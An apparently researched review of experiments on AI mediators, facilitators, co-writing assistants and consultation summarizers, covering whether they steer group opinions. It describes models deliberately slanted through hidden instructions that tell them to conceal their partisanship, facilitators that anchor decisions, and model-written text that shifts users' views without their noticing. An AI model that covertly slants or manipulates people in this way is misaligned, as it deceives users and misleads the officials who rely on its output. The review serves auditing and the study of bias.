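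The experiments show that the Habermas Machine's procedure makes groups converge. Opinions in the assembly also drifted on some questions, but the experiments do not establish why.

### Later work on the data

Tessler and colleagues published their data, which Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) used in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* to test whether ambiguous statements win more support. Michiel Bakker, who helped develop the Habermas Machine, coauthored the 2026 paper.

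They consider a statement ambiguous if people disagree about what it would mean in particular cases. GPT-5 invented the cases and a varied set of people to judge them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played these people, deciding whether the statement permitted or prohibited each case. If a share $x$ of the judgments are that it permits a case, the disagreement about that case is

$$d = 4x(1-x)$$

This equals 1 when the judgments split evenly, 0.36 when they split nine to one, and 0 when they are unanimous. The ambiguity score is the average over all cases.

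Dong and colleagues scored about 70 group statements on each of eight topics, all from groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. Participants were less likely to strongly agree with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to slightly agree or be neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity therefore seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

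This counts against the idea that people endorsed the machine's statements because of their vagueness. The evidence is limited, though, because the machine had already selected these statements for predicted endorsement, which may have removed the vaguest drafts. The simulated judgments behind the ambiguity scores are also uncertain. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with scores based on human judgments, and the researchers did not run a similar check on the Habermas Machine data.

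*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment on a different procedure, in which an AI system guided participants' reflection before a group discussion. Their opinions moved an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during the reflection, compared with 0.24 in a control condition. During the discussion that followed, opinions moved more in the control group (0.70 points) than in the AI group (0.55). The AI may therefore have affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. These averages do not measure direction, and the researchers acknowledge that the early shift could be either constructive reflection or "undesirable AI steering".

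No known reanalysis of the Habermas Machine data tests for a political lean, and no known study has repeated the full experiment with a current model. A replication would be useful because an organization building a mediator today would probably start from a chatbot, and a chatbot-based mediator might steer its groups even if we knew that Chinchilla did not.

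## Live group discussions with a model as facilitator

Unlike the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, several experiments on live discussion include comparison groups with no model. Participants talk to one another in a text chat, so they read each other's arguments directly and not only through a mediator's draft.

### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 participants decide how to divide $7,200 of real donations. The nine charities included aid for Sudan, eye care in India, ocean cleaning and the Global Fund for Women. In each of three rounds, a group of three considered three of the charities. Each member privately divided 100% among them, the group talked for five minutes, and each member then made a final division. The average of the three final divisions became the group's allocation.

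The first study (204 participants) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, each given only brief instructions to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second (675 participants) compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarized what people had said. The other looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or hasty agreement, and responded mainly with short questions. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

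The researchers measured agreement with a consensus score that uses Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 100 means all three members chose the same division. The researchers ranked the groups by this score and gave those with more agreement a greater say in where the money went. A group could therefore increase its influence by agreeing on almost any division.

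### Agreement barely changed, but some of the money moved

The table shows the main results of the second study.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarizing | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consensus before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Average consensus after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
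| Messages from participants per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. The median score after discussion was 100, which left little room for improvement. Groups with the questioning facilitator gained 7.1 points, the same as groups with no facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive.

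The Global Fund for Women nevertheless received a smaller share when a facilitator was present. The loss was small. If the money was spread evenly across the conditions and rounds, the two shifts together cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second study distributed. It still received $712, slightly more than a ninth of the total. But a consistent shift of 5.5 points could matter a great deal in a town's budget, and a measure of agreement wouldn't reveal it.

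### Anchoring or political lean?

A left lean would not easily explain this result. The fund supports women's rights and women-led organizations, so a left-leaning facilitator should have raised its share. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested also made posts about feminism more favorable.

Parisi and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on reading the transcripts. Facilitators often repeated the divisions that participants suggested, including unusual ones. A repeated number can become an *anchor*, a figure that pulls later judgments toward it, and a proposal may also seem more legitimate after the facilitator restates it. Suppose three members want to give a charity 30%, 30% and 0%. Their average is 20%, but if the facilitator keeps returning to the 0%, they may settle on 10%.

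One discussion from the first study shows how this might happen. The group had to divide money among two animal charities and housing for orphans. One person had chosen 40/40/20, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. Gemini mentioned the 50/50/0 split in each of its next five messages and asked the members to confirm it, which they all did. But it also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans. All three members preferred the animal charities, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

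The incentive to agree may have strengthened the anchoring. With five minutes to talk and a reward for matching one another, people had good reason to accept whichever exact figures were in front of them. A group with more time and no such reward might resist an anchor more easily.

Anchoring can explain why a facilitator without a political lean would move a group, but it doesn't explain why the women's fund lost money on average. Members of another group might want to give the fund 30%, 30% and 60%, and repeating the 60% would raise its share. Such increases would cancel out the decreases in other groups unless low proposals were more common or the facilitators repeated them more often. Researchers could check this by recording whether each repeated figure was above or below the group's average and whether the group then moved toward it.

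The difference between the two strategies also fits this explanation poorly. Parisi and colleagues noticed the repetition especially in the summarizing facilitator, yet the fund lost more with the questioning one. The 1.7-point gap may be due to chance, or being asked for reasons may have led people toward charities whose work was easier to describe. In one group without a facilitator, a participant called the women's fund "too vague" and wanted to know how it would use the money. The experiment did not test whether asking for reasons had this effect.

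Simple mistakes by the model can also change how money is divided. In a discussion about splitting money between rainforests, children in remote villages and Sudan, GPT-5 mini began by suggesting three divisions, and one participant just picked the second. Later, another participant asked for 40-40-20 and added that the 20 was for rainforests, but the model counted it as 40% for rainforests and 20% for Sudan. It therefore proposed 21% for rainforests and 45% for Sudan. With the figures the participant appears to have meant, the same calculation would have given about 14% and 52%. The group ran out of time before agreeing. Errors like this probably cancel out across many groups, but they can change the result for a single group.

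### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues designed the second study to detect changes in consensus, and they describe the shifts in allocations as exploratory. Two facilitators and nine charities allow 18 comparisons. The researchers report P < 0.001 for both results on the women's fund, and both would remain significant after a correction for 18 tests.

A bigger concern is that the test may not have accounted for people sharing a group. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which treats observations as independent. That is reasonable if each observation is a group's average, but the published description doesn't make clear whether they analysed groups or individuals. The three members of a group usually gave almost identical answers after a discussion, so counting them separately would nearly triple the apparent sample size and make the standard error too small by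 a factor of up to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. With an error that large, a reported P value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06.

The comparison also used only people's final allocations. Some groups may have liked the women's fund more from the start, or considered it alongside less popular charities. Random assignment makes large differences of this kind unlikely but doesn't rule them out. The researchers had everyone's allocations from before the discussion, so they could have compared how much each group changed. The two facilitators' results also support each other less than they seem to, because both were compared with the same groups without a facilitator. If those groups happened to favor the fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share.

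Parisi and colleagues also found that shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, and suggest that outlying proposals have more influence there. Chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of more variable figures differ more from sample to sample. In the first study, Gemini appeared to increase the share for the International Fund for Animal Welfare, but the comparison groups without a facilitator came from the second study and may have differed in other ways.

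The experiment had no human facilitators, and a person who repeated the group's proposals might create the same anchors. The problem would then lie in this style of facilitation, not in language models. The finding justifies a larger test with the women's fund as the main outcome, but it is not yet firm evidence that facilitators steer groups.

### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the second study clearly preferred having a facilitator. When explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in 90 comments about the summarizing facilitator and 106 about the questioning one, saying for example that it "made sure everyone was heard". Inclusion was the most common theme for the two combined, although more participants praised the summarizing facilitator for its recaps than for inclusion, and more praised the questioning one for its questions.

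The transcripts don't show more equal participation. Messages were spread about as unevenly among participants with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". But in surveys taken right after a discussion, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one, which complicates that description. The impression of greater inclusion appears mainly in their later explanations of which version they preferred.

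Counting messages may also miss part of what people meant. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's proposal and the others take it up, that person has gained influence without writing anything more. It would be better to track whose proposals end up in the final decision. Repetition could also do harm through anchoring, by giving an unusual proposal too much weight.

Another experiment found the opposite gap. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event, with facts about the cities distributed among the members. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator and 47%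 of those with a human. But members of the GPT-4o groups did not feel any more able to contribute.

The reason may be that the model addressed individuals more often. On average, 68% of its messages were addressed to a particular member, often one who had said little, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so a professional might have done better. Together, the two experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how equally a group participates and can err in either direction.

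In the first charity study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, about five times as much as the three people combined. They liked Claude Haiku least, although it wrote less than half as much and its groups exchanged slightly more messages. People may have preferred the other two for reasons unrelated to length. Still, developers who train a facilitator on such preferences could produce one that talks more and leaves participants less room to speak.

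It would also do little to discourage steering, because each participant sees only one group, and a shift of a few points becomes visible only when someone averages the results of many. Parisi and colleagues add that some of the preference may come from novelty and fade with use.

### Decisions with a right answer

The city experiment was a *hidden-profile task*, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine what each knows. Such tasks have a correct choice, so they show whether a facilitator moves a group toward or away from it. Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that every member's own information favored the same inferior city.

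Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than unfacilitated groups, but did not choose better. They picked the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator and 30% for groups with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the model's true effect could be between a drop of about 23 points and a rise of about 7, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate shift in either direction.

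A facilitator can apparently change what a group discusses without changing its decision. If the GPT-4o groups had counted the good and bad points their members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Instead, they appeared to give more weight to information about the inferior city, which everyone had initially preferred, than to information about the others.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. The facilitator used GPT-5 to decide when to summarize, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It did not know which candidate was best. Everyone chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% of groups without it.

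This outcome measures both accuracy and agreement, since a group with two correct votes and one wrong vote counted as a failure. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often on any candidate rather than from better judgment. The task was probably easier than the choice of city, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate and the group had no shared mistake to overcome.

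Even so, the experiment shows that a facilitator can change a group's decisions without knowing the right answer or, as far as anyone can tell, preferring any option. The researchers might call this help rather than steering, because the information came from the participants. Political discussions have no agreed right answer with which to make that distinction.

Córdova and colleagues also tested a version in which the facilitator wrote to each member privately. It produced exactly the same share of correct decisions, but participants rated it lower on seven of eight questions about the facilitator. Some disliked that members received different messages. Private messages would also make steering harder to notice, because members couldn't compare what the facilitator had told each of them.

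### Seeking common ground or adding missing views

A facilitator could push a group further in the direction it already leans. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two facilitators, both using DeepSeek-V4, in discussions of two Dutch climate policies, a requirement that homeowners improve energy performance and an expansion of offshore wind. One facilitator summarized the discussion and looked for common ground. The other used a survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a viewpoint that nobody in the discussion had expressed, and presented arguments for it.

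With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction of their initial average. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members opposed the policy at first. With the other facilitator, most groups became more moderate. The common-ground result resembles the movement toward majorities in the Habermas Machine experiments, and it suggests how a facilitator with no political lean could shift opinion left in one group and right in another.

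The evidence is very limited. Only 16 students took part, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The study also had no groups without a facilitator for comparison. Like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk among themselves, so the common-ground facilitator may have only failed to prevent this, not caused it.

The other facilitator can steer a group by adding arguments that no participant made, even when they make the group more moderate. The model chooses which missing viewpoint to add. If it were consistently more likely to add a missing environmentalist view than a missing view from worried homeowners, additions meant to balance discussions would tilt them toward the environmentalists.

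*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* offers some evidence against a general drift, although its AI system did not facilitate the discussions. From start to finish, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with a fixed set of reflection materials and 0.79 in the control condition. The direction of change did not differ either, and the researchers take these results as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. A large, uniform push therefore seems unlikely, but opposite shifts in different groups could still cancel out in the overall average.

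## Experiments with deliberately slanted models

In the group experiments, nobody knew in advance which way the model leaned, or whether it leaned at all. Other researchers have deliberately slanted a model and tested whether its users moved in the same direction. Their participants worked alone, so the results show whether a model's lean can pass to one person, but not how it would affect a group.

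### Advice from a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. To create the slant, they put hidden text in front of every message, instructing the model to respond as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican" and to avoid words such as "liberal" or "Republican" that would reveal it. Participants did not know that the versions differed.

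In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, questioned the model about each, and gave their opinions again. One topic usually appeals to liberals (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, a wildlife law) and the other to conservatives (a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage). The table shows how far each slanted model moved people compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a shift toward the conservative position, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

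| Participants | Topic usually appeals to | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservatives | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Republicans | Conservatives | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Democrats | Liberals | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Republicans | Liberals | +0.20 | +1.42* |

The coefficients +0.98 and +1.44 come from an ordinal logistic regression. In the usual form of that model, they multiply the odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7 and 4.2, respectively.

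Three of the five significant shifts went against the participants' own party. Fisher and colleagues also write that people shifted more when the model shared their politics, but only the last row of the table fits that claim.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the model a first budget, discussed its feedback and then made a final division. The liberal model had instructions to favor education and welfare, and the conservative model to favor public safety and veterans. The largest changes came from people whose model opposed their party:

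| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

Compared with their own first budgets, both groups moved about a twelfth of the budget from services their own side tends to favor to services the other side favors. The researchers also compared the slanted models with the neutral one, and 12 of 16 comparisons were significant.

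About half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget. In the first task, only about 6% asked for its opinion, and most used the model like a search engine. People can therefore pick up a slant without asking for advice.

### Framing rather than harder selling

To find out how the slanted models influenced people, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations, first for persuasion techniques such as repetition and appeals to authority or values. The three versions used these techniques in similar proportions, although the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07).

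It then labeled the framing, meaning which aspects of an issue the model stressed. Here the versions differed clearly (P ≤ 0.001). The conservative model emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized a more equitable society and vulnerable residents.

The slant therefore seems to have worked through the choice of what to emphasize. The evidence is inconclusive because the researchers didn't vary the framing separately, and a model told to favor public safety could hardly avoid talking about safety. If this explanation is right, though, a mediator could influence people without sounding persuasive. A position score can also miss this kind of slant.

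### Was the neutral model neutral?

On the liberal topics, the neutral model moved both parties to the left, which may be why the liberal model had no further effect. A comparison with no model would help separate the effect of the slant from that of discussing the topic.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants held voice conversations with a model, and the researchers measured their opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with people who talked to no model, participants whose model argued for "not far enough" moved by −0.96, and those whose model argued for "too far" moved by +0.38.

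If the two models' slants had equally strong effects in opposite directions, half the difference between these figures (0.67) estimates the effect of the slant, and half their sum (−0.29) estimates a shift that happened whichever side the model took. A third model with no assigned side produced a similar shift of −0.37. An experiment with only one slanted model would have measured the two effects combined.

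### Writing with a slanted assistant

Mediators write text, so experiments with writing assistants are in some ways a closer comparison. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions in favor of social media for some of these writers and against it for the rest.

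Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the assistant's side. Independent judges scored each sentence from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), and the average score shifted by 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Attitudes in a later survey moved less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Among people who used the assistant slanted in favor of social media, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote without an assistant.

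Laziness explains only part of the shift in the posts. The assistant wrote just 11.5% of the sentences by itself. Posts written in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38, and those that took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier view only at the end, from memory. The assistant had apparently shifted those memories too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so people may not be able to report reliably whether they changed their minds.

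Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later published two experiments in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people took part in the first, on standardized tests in education. An assistant that favored the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group.

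The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while the control group's did not. The effect is therefore not limited to topics people know little about.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by showing 19 people replays of their own writing sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, and the writers switched from developing an idea to judging whether they agreed with the suggested one. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

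Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that the topics the assistant raised predicted what people wrote about, even after allowing for text they had accepted directly. This analysis reuses the earlier data, and all the co-writing studies share several authors, so replication by another team would be valuable.

### Noticing the slant and being warned about it

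Few writers in the 2023 experiment noticed a problem with the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose opinion it shared said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it opposed.

Noticing the bias may not help much either. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of people with a slanted model correctly said that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than it did the others. This evidence is weak because many of them may have been guessing. The question had two "yes" answers and two "no" answers, so guessing would have produced about 50%. The researchers also warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

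The warnings in the second *Science Advances* experiment are a better test. Some participants were told before writing that the assistant was biased and others afterward, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, is quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* as saying that "nothing helped". This may be because a general warning doesn't supply the arguments that a biased text leaves out. Dolan reports that the team wonders whether warnings would work better alongside each suggestion.

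Other factors that might help people resist a slanted model have shown limited effect. Fisher and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI shifted less on a few measures, but only a minority claimed such knowledge and the pattern was inconsistent. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment with 1,523 people in which neither trust in language models, familiarity with them nor belief in their neutrality significantly changed how far people moved. But the researchers stopped recruiting under a futility rule, which ends a study when more participants seem unlikely to produce a clear result, so these null findings may be only weak evidence that the factors don't matter.

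### From one user to a group

No known experiment has given some groups a mediator with a left-wing slant and others one with a right-wing slant. The nearest experiments varied something else or didn't vary the politics at all:

- *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) had 894 adults take part in discussions with an AI facilitator, which had instructions to stay neutral on contested motions. Opinions moved toward the motions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in both of its studies. The researchers warn that such facilitators could be misused to steer groups.
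- *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion and persistence of AI members in a task about agreeing on descriptions, which had no political content.
- *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) added an AI devil's advocate to 12 groups of four people.

We therefore have to infer effects on groups from experiments on single users. The most important difference between these experiments and ordinary use is that ordinary models lean much less. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side and at most 6% took the other, a margin of at least 80 points. A model that favored one side by 55 to 45 would have a margin of 10 points.

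If influence shrinks in proportion, which nobody has tested, the shift in attitudes would fall from 0.2 to 0.025 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 25,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. The influence on any one person would be negligible, but a study of a few hundred people could not rule it out.

The participants' own opinions should also restrain a mediator. Jakesch and colleagues first gave their assistant a hidden instruction to slant its suggestions, but it still followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they had to insert a second instruction throughout the text. A mediator with a mild lean and five clear opinions to work from would probably stay closer to those opinions.

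Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments also had some protection because they wrote their opinions before they saw any machine-written text. It couldn't interrupt their thinking as the autocomplete suggestions did. And reading a finished statement is more like reading the list of arguments, which had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

A group also has more chances to catch a slant. Suppose a statement favors the views of three members out of five, and people notice as often as they did in the 2023 experiment. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

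$$1 - 0.9^3 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.64$$

For five members who all share the slant, it is only 0.41. These figures are probably too high for an ordinary model, whose lean would be harder to see. Critiques in the Habermas Machine are also private, so a member who notices a slant can tell the mediator but not the other members. The critiques that Tessler and colleagues collected made the statements more popular, but that doesn't show that critiques would remove a slant.

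Other differences should make a mediator more influential than a chatbot giving advice. People read a group statement as a report of what their neighbors think, so a statement that misreports the group could move them toward a view they wrongly believe the majority holds.

This influence may not be unique to machines. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found that 200 people discussing policy in Hebrew changed their opinions by similar amounts whether their partner was a human or a language model. But one model can write for thousands of groups, far more than a human mediator can work with. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a biased model used by many people could shift opinion across a whole population.

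These experiments show that a strongly slanted model can change people's opinions without most of them noticing. An ordinary mediator would probably change opinions far less. The text it produces is a greater concern, because the slant in the 2023 experiment shifted what people wrote more than twice as far as it shifted the opinions they later reported. A slanted group statement could therefore mislead the officials who read it even if no one in the group had changed their mind.

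## Checks on mediators and summarizers in public use

In the experiments with slanted models, researchers used hidden instructions to give each model its politics. Companies also write instructions for the models they deploy, and usually don't show them to users. The social network X publishes some of its instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to follow their editing experiment with an audit of a feature in public use.

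### One line in Grok's instructions

X's "Explain this post" button has the chatbot Grok add context to a user's post. Grok works from one person's post and doesn't write on behalf of a group, so it isn't acting as a mediator here, but it can affect how readers understand the post.

Tsirtsis and colleagues chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion, all first published in 2016 and still online. They put each post's address into X's published instructions and sent the result to Grok 4.1 Fast with web search on. Grok wrote five explanations per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labeled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

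For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it.

Supporting claims alone don't reveal a lean, because a chatbot that flattered everyone would also produce many of them. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of post:

$$\text{support bias} = P(\text{pro-life claim} \mid \text{pro-life post}) - P(\text{pro-choice claim} \mid \text{pro-choice post})$$

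$$\text{opposition bias} = P(\text{pro-life claim} \mid \text{pro-choice post}) - P(\text{pro-choice claim} \mid \text{pro-life post})$$

Support bias and opposition bias are both zero if Grok supports and contradicts the two sides equally often. The estimated support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), so Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a post from the other side. The opposition bias was much smaller, at 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08).

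X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers reran the test, removing one guideline at a time. Most of the gap came from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" while remaining objective. ("Based" is slang for being unafraid of controversy.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. A guideline to provide scientific evidence made claims less neutral, but for both sides.

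The line doesn't mention abortion or name a political side. Grok may have treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream one, in which case a general instruction to be skeptical would have pushed it away from that view. If so, the same line could push Grok the other way on a topic where it treated the conservative view as mainstream.

The result is also contrary to the left lean that questionnaires find in most models. An audit of a model with no instructions may therefore give the wrong direction of lean for a service built on it. X could reverse the result by editing one sentence in the instructions, without retraining Grok, so an audit of the service can also go out of date quickly.

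The audit covered a single topic, and one model labeled every claim. In the examples given to that model, a plain fact counted as support if it helped one side. One such fact was that childbirth carries a higher risk of death than abortion. A stricter model might have labeled more claims neutral. But the same model labeled claims about the same posts with and without the line, so a fixed lean in its labels would not easily explain the change. The researchers rebuilt the feature from its published instructions, so the live button may work differently. They did not test whether the explanations changed readers' opinions.

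### Sensemaker in Bowling Green

In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents how the area should change over the next 25 years. Tech Brew (2025) reports that residents submitted nearly 4,000 responses and cast more than a million votes on them in a month. Local leaders used Sensemaker, a language-model tool from Google's Jigsaw division, to analyze the results. According to Jigsaw, the tool summarizes statements and votes into topics, themes and areas of agreement.

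Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports an average saving of 28 days of work and says that 83% of the residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* notes that the time saving comes from Jigsaw's own survey of local leaders. These figures measure efficiency and satisfaction, so they can't show whether the report was accurate or whether its errors favored one side.

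The instructions for Jigsaw's *Sensemaking tools* describe a step where the model checks its own work for accuracy. This may catch a quotation filed under the wrong topic, but it is a weaker check for political lean, because the model may have the same lean when it checks.

The residents' votes could provide a better check. An auditor could compare how much space the report gave to equally popular proposals from the left and the right. The votes could also show how widespread the reported agreement was. Gizmodo emphasizes how much residents agreed once their ideas were anonymous, but a tool designed to find agreement will make it prominent even if residents were divided on many other proposals.

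### How the UK government tested Consult

The UK government's Consult tool sorts the public's written responses to policy proposals. According to *Consult*, a page from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the tool first classifies whether each response agrees with the proposal, then generates topics and merges similar ones. It rewords any topic that implies a position, so "A ban would hurt small shops" might become "effects on small shops", and then assigns the responses to the resulting topics. This keeps the topic names neutral, but readers have to rely on the first step to know which side people took.

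Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Staff also reviewed all 2,000 responses by hand. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that the tool and the staff agreed "the majority of the time" and that their differences had a "negligible" effect on how the themes ranked.

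The UK government gave the tool an F1 score of 0.76 in this test. F1 combines precision and recall, here with the human labels as the standard:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Consult later had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 on responses to the Independent Water Commission, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Two human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. This is good evidence that the tool sorts responses about as consistently as people do, but F1 doesn't measure whether its errors favour one side.

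### Ninety percent agreement with a lean

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan to close a high street to cars, and human coders find 500 in favor and 500 against. Two tools each agree with the coders on 900 responses.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters counted as opponents | 50 | 0 |
| Opponents counted as supporters | 50 | 100 |
| Agreement with human coders | 90% | 90% |
| Average F1 for the two sides | 0.90 | 0.90 |
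| Reported result | 500 for, 500 against | 600 for, 400 against |

Tool A's errors cancel out, while Tool B's turn an even split into a clear majority. If each error were equally likely to favor either side, then out of 100 errors, between 40 and 60 would favor each side about 96% of the time. Tool B's pattern would therefore be easy to detect if its developer published how many errors went in each direction.

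The comparison is harder when the sides differ in size. If 900 people oppose the closure and 100 support it, a tool that misreads 10% of each side will turn 90 opponents into supporters and only 10 supporters into opponents. It will report 180 supporters instead of 100, although its error rate is the same for both sides. Evaluators should therefore compare the error rate for each side, not just count the errors.

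An unchanged ranking is only partly reassuring, because a tool can misstate the size of a majority without reversing it. If 550 people oppose the closure and 450 support it, misreading 40 opponents as supporters reduces the opponents' lead from 100 to 20. The human coders may lean too, and a tool that shares their lean will score well against their labels.

Officials always review Consult's themes and sorting, which gives them a chance to correct a lean, but they may accept a doubtful label because the tool suggested it. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated a similar tool by comparing its output with a separate human analysis and by having reviewers see and amend its output. The separate analysis is the better check for a lean because the tool could not have influenced the people who did it.

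### Model-written Community Notes

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate them, and X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, language models have also been able to propose notes, though people still rate them.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the Community Writer, which their company, SpaceXAI, runs. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful. A version of Grok post-trained on Community Notes data drafts the notes, and other models discard those that raters seem unlikely to find helpful. The Community Writer therefore selects texts by predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine does. The company's main results concern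 helpfulness, speed and how many ratings the notes needed, not political direction.

Requiring approval from both sides should block openly partisan notes, but it doesn't ensure that the two sides' posts receive equal scrutiny. *Request a Note* (2025) found that among posts users wanted checked, those from right-leaning accounts were more likely to receive a note. Contributors may have been biased, or those accounts may have posted more misleading claims. Either way, the Community Writer could reproduce the pattern, because it chooses posts with a model trained to predict which ones will get a helpful note.

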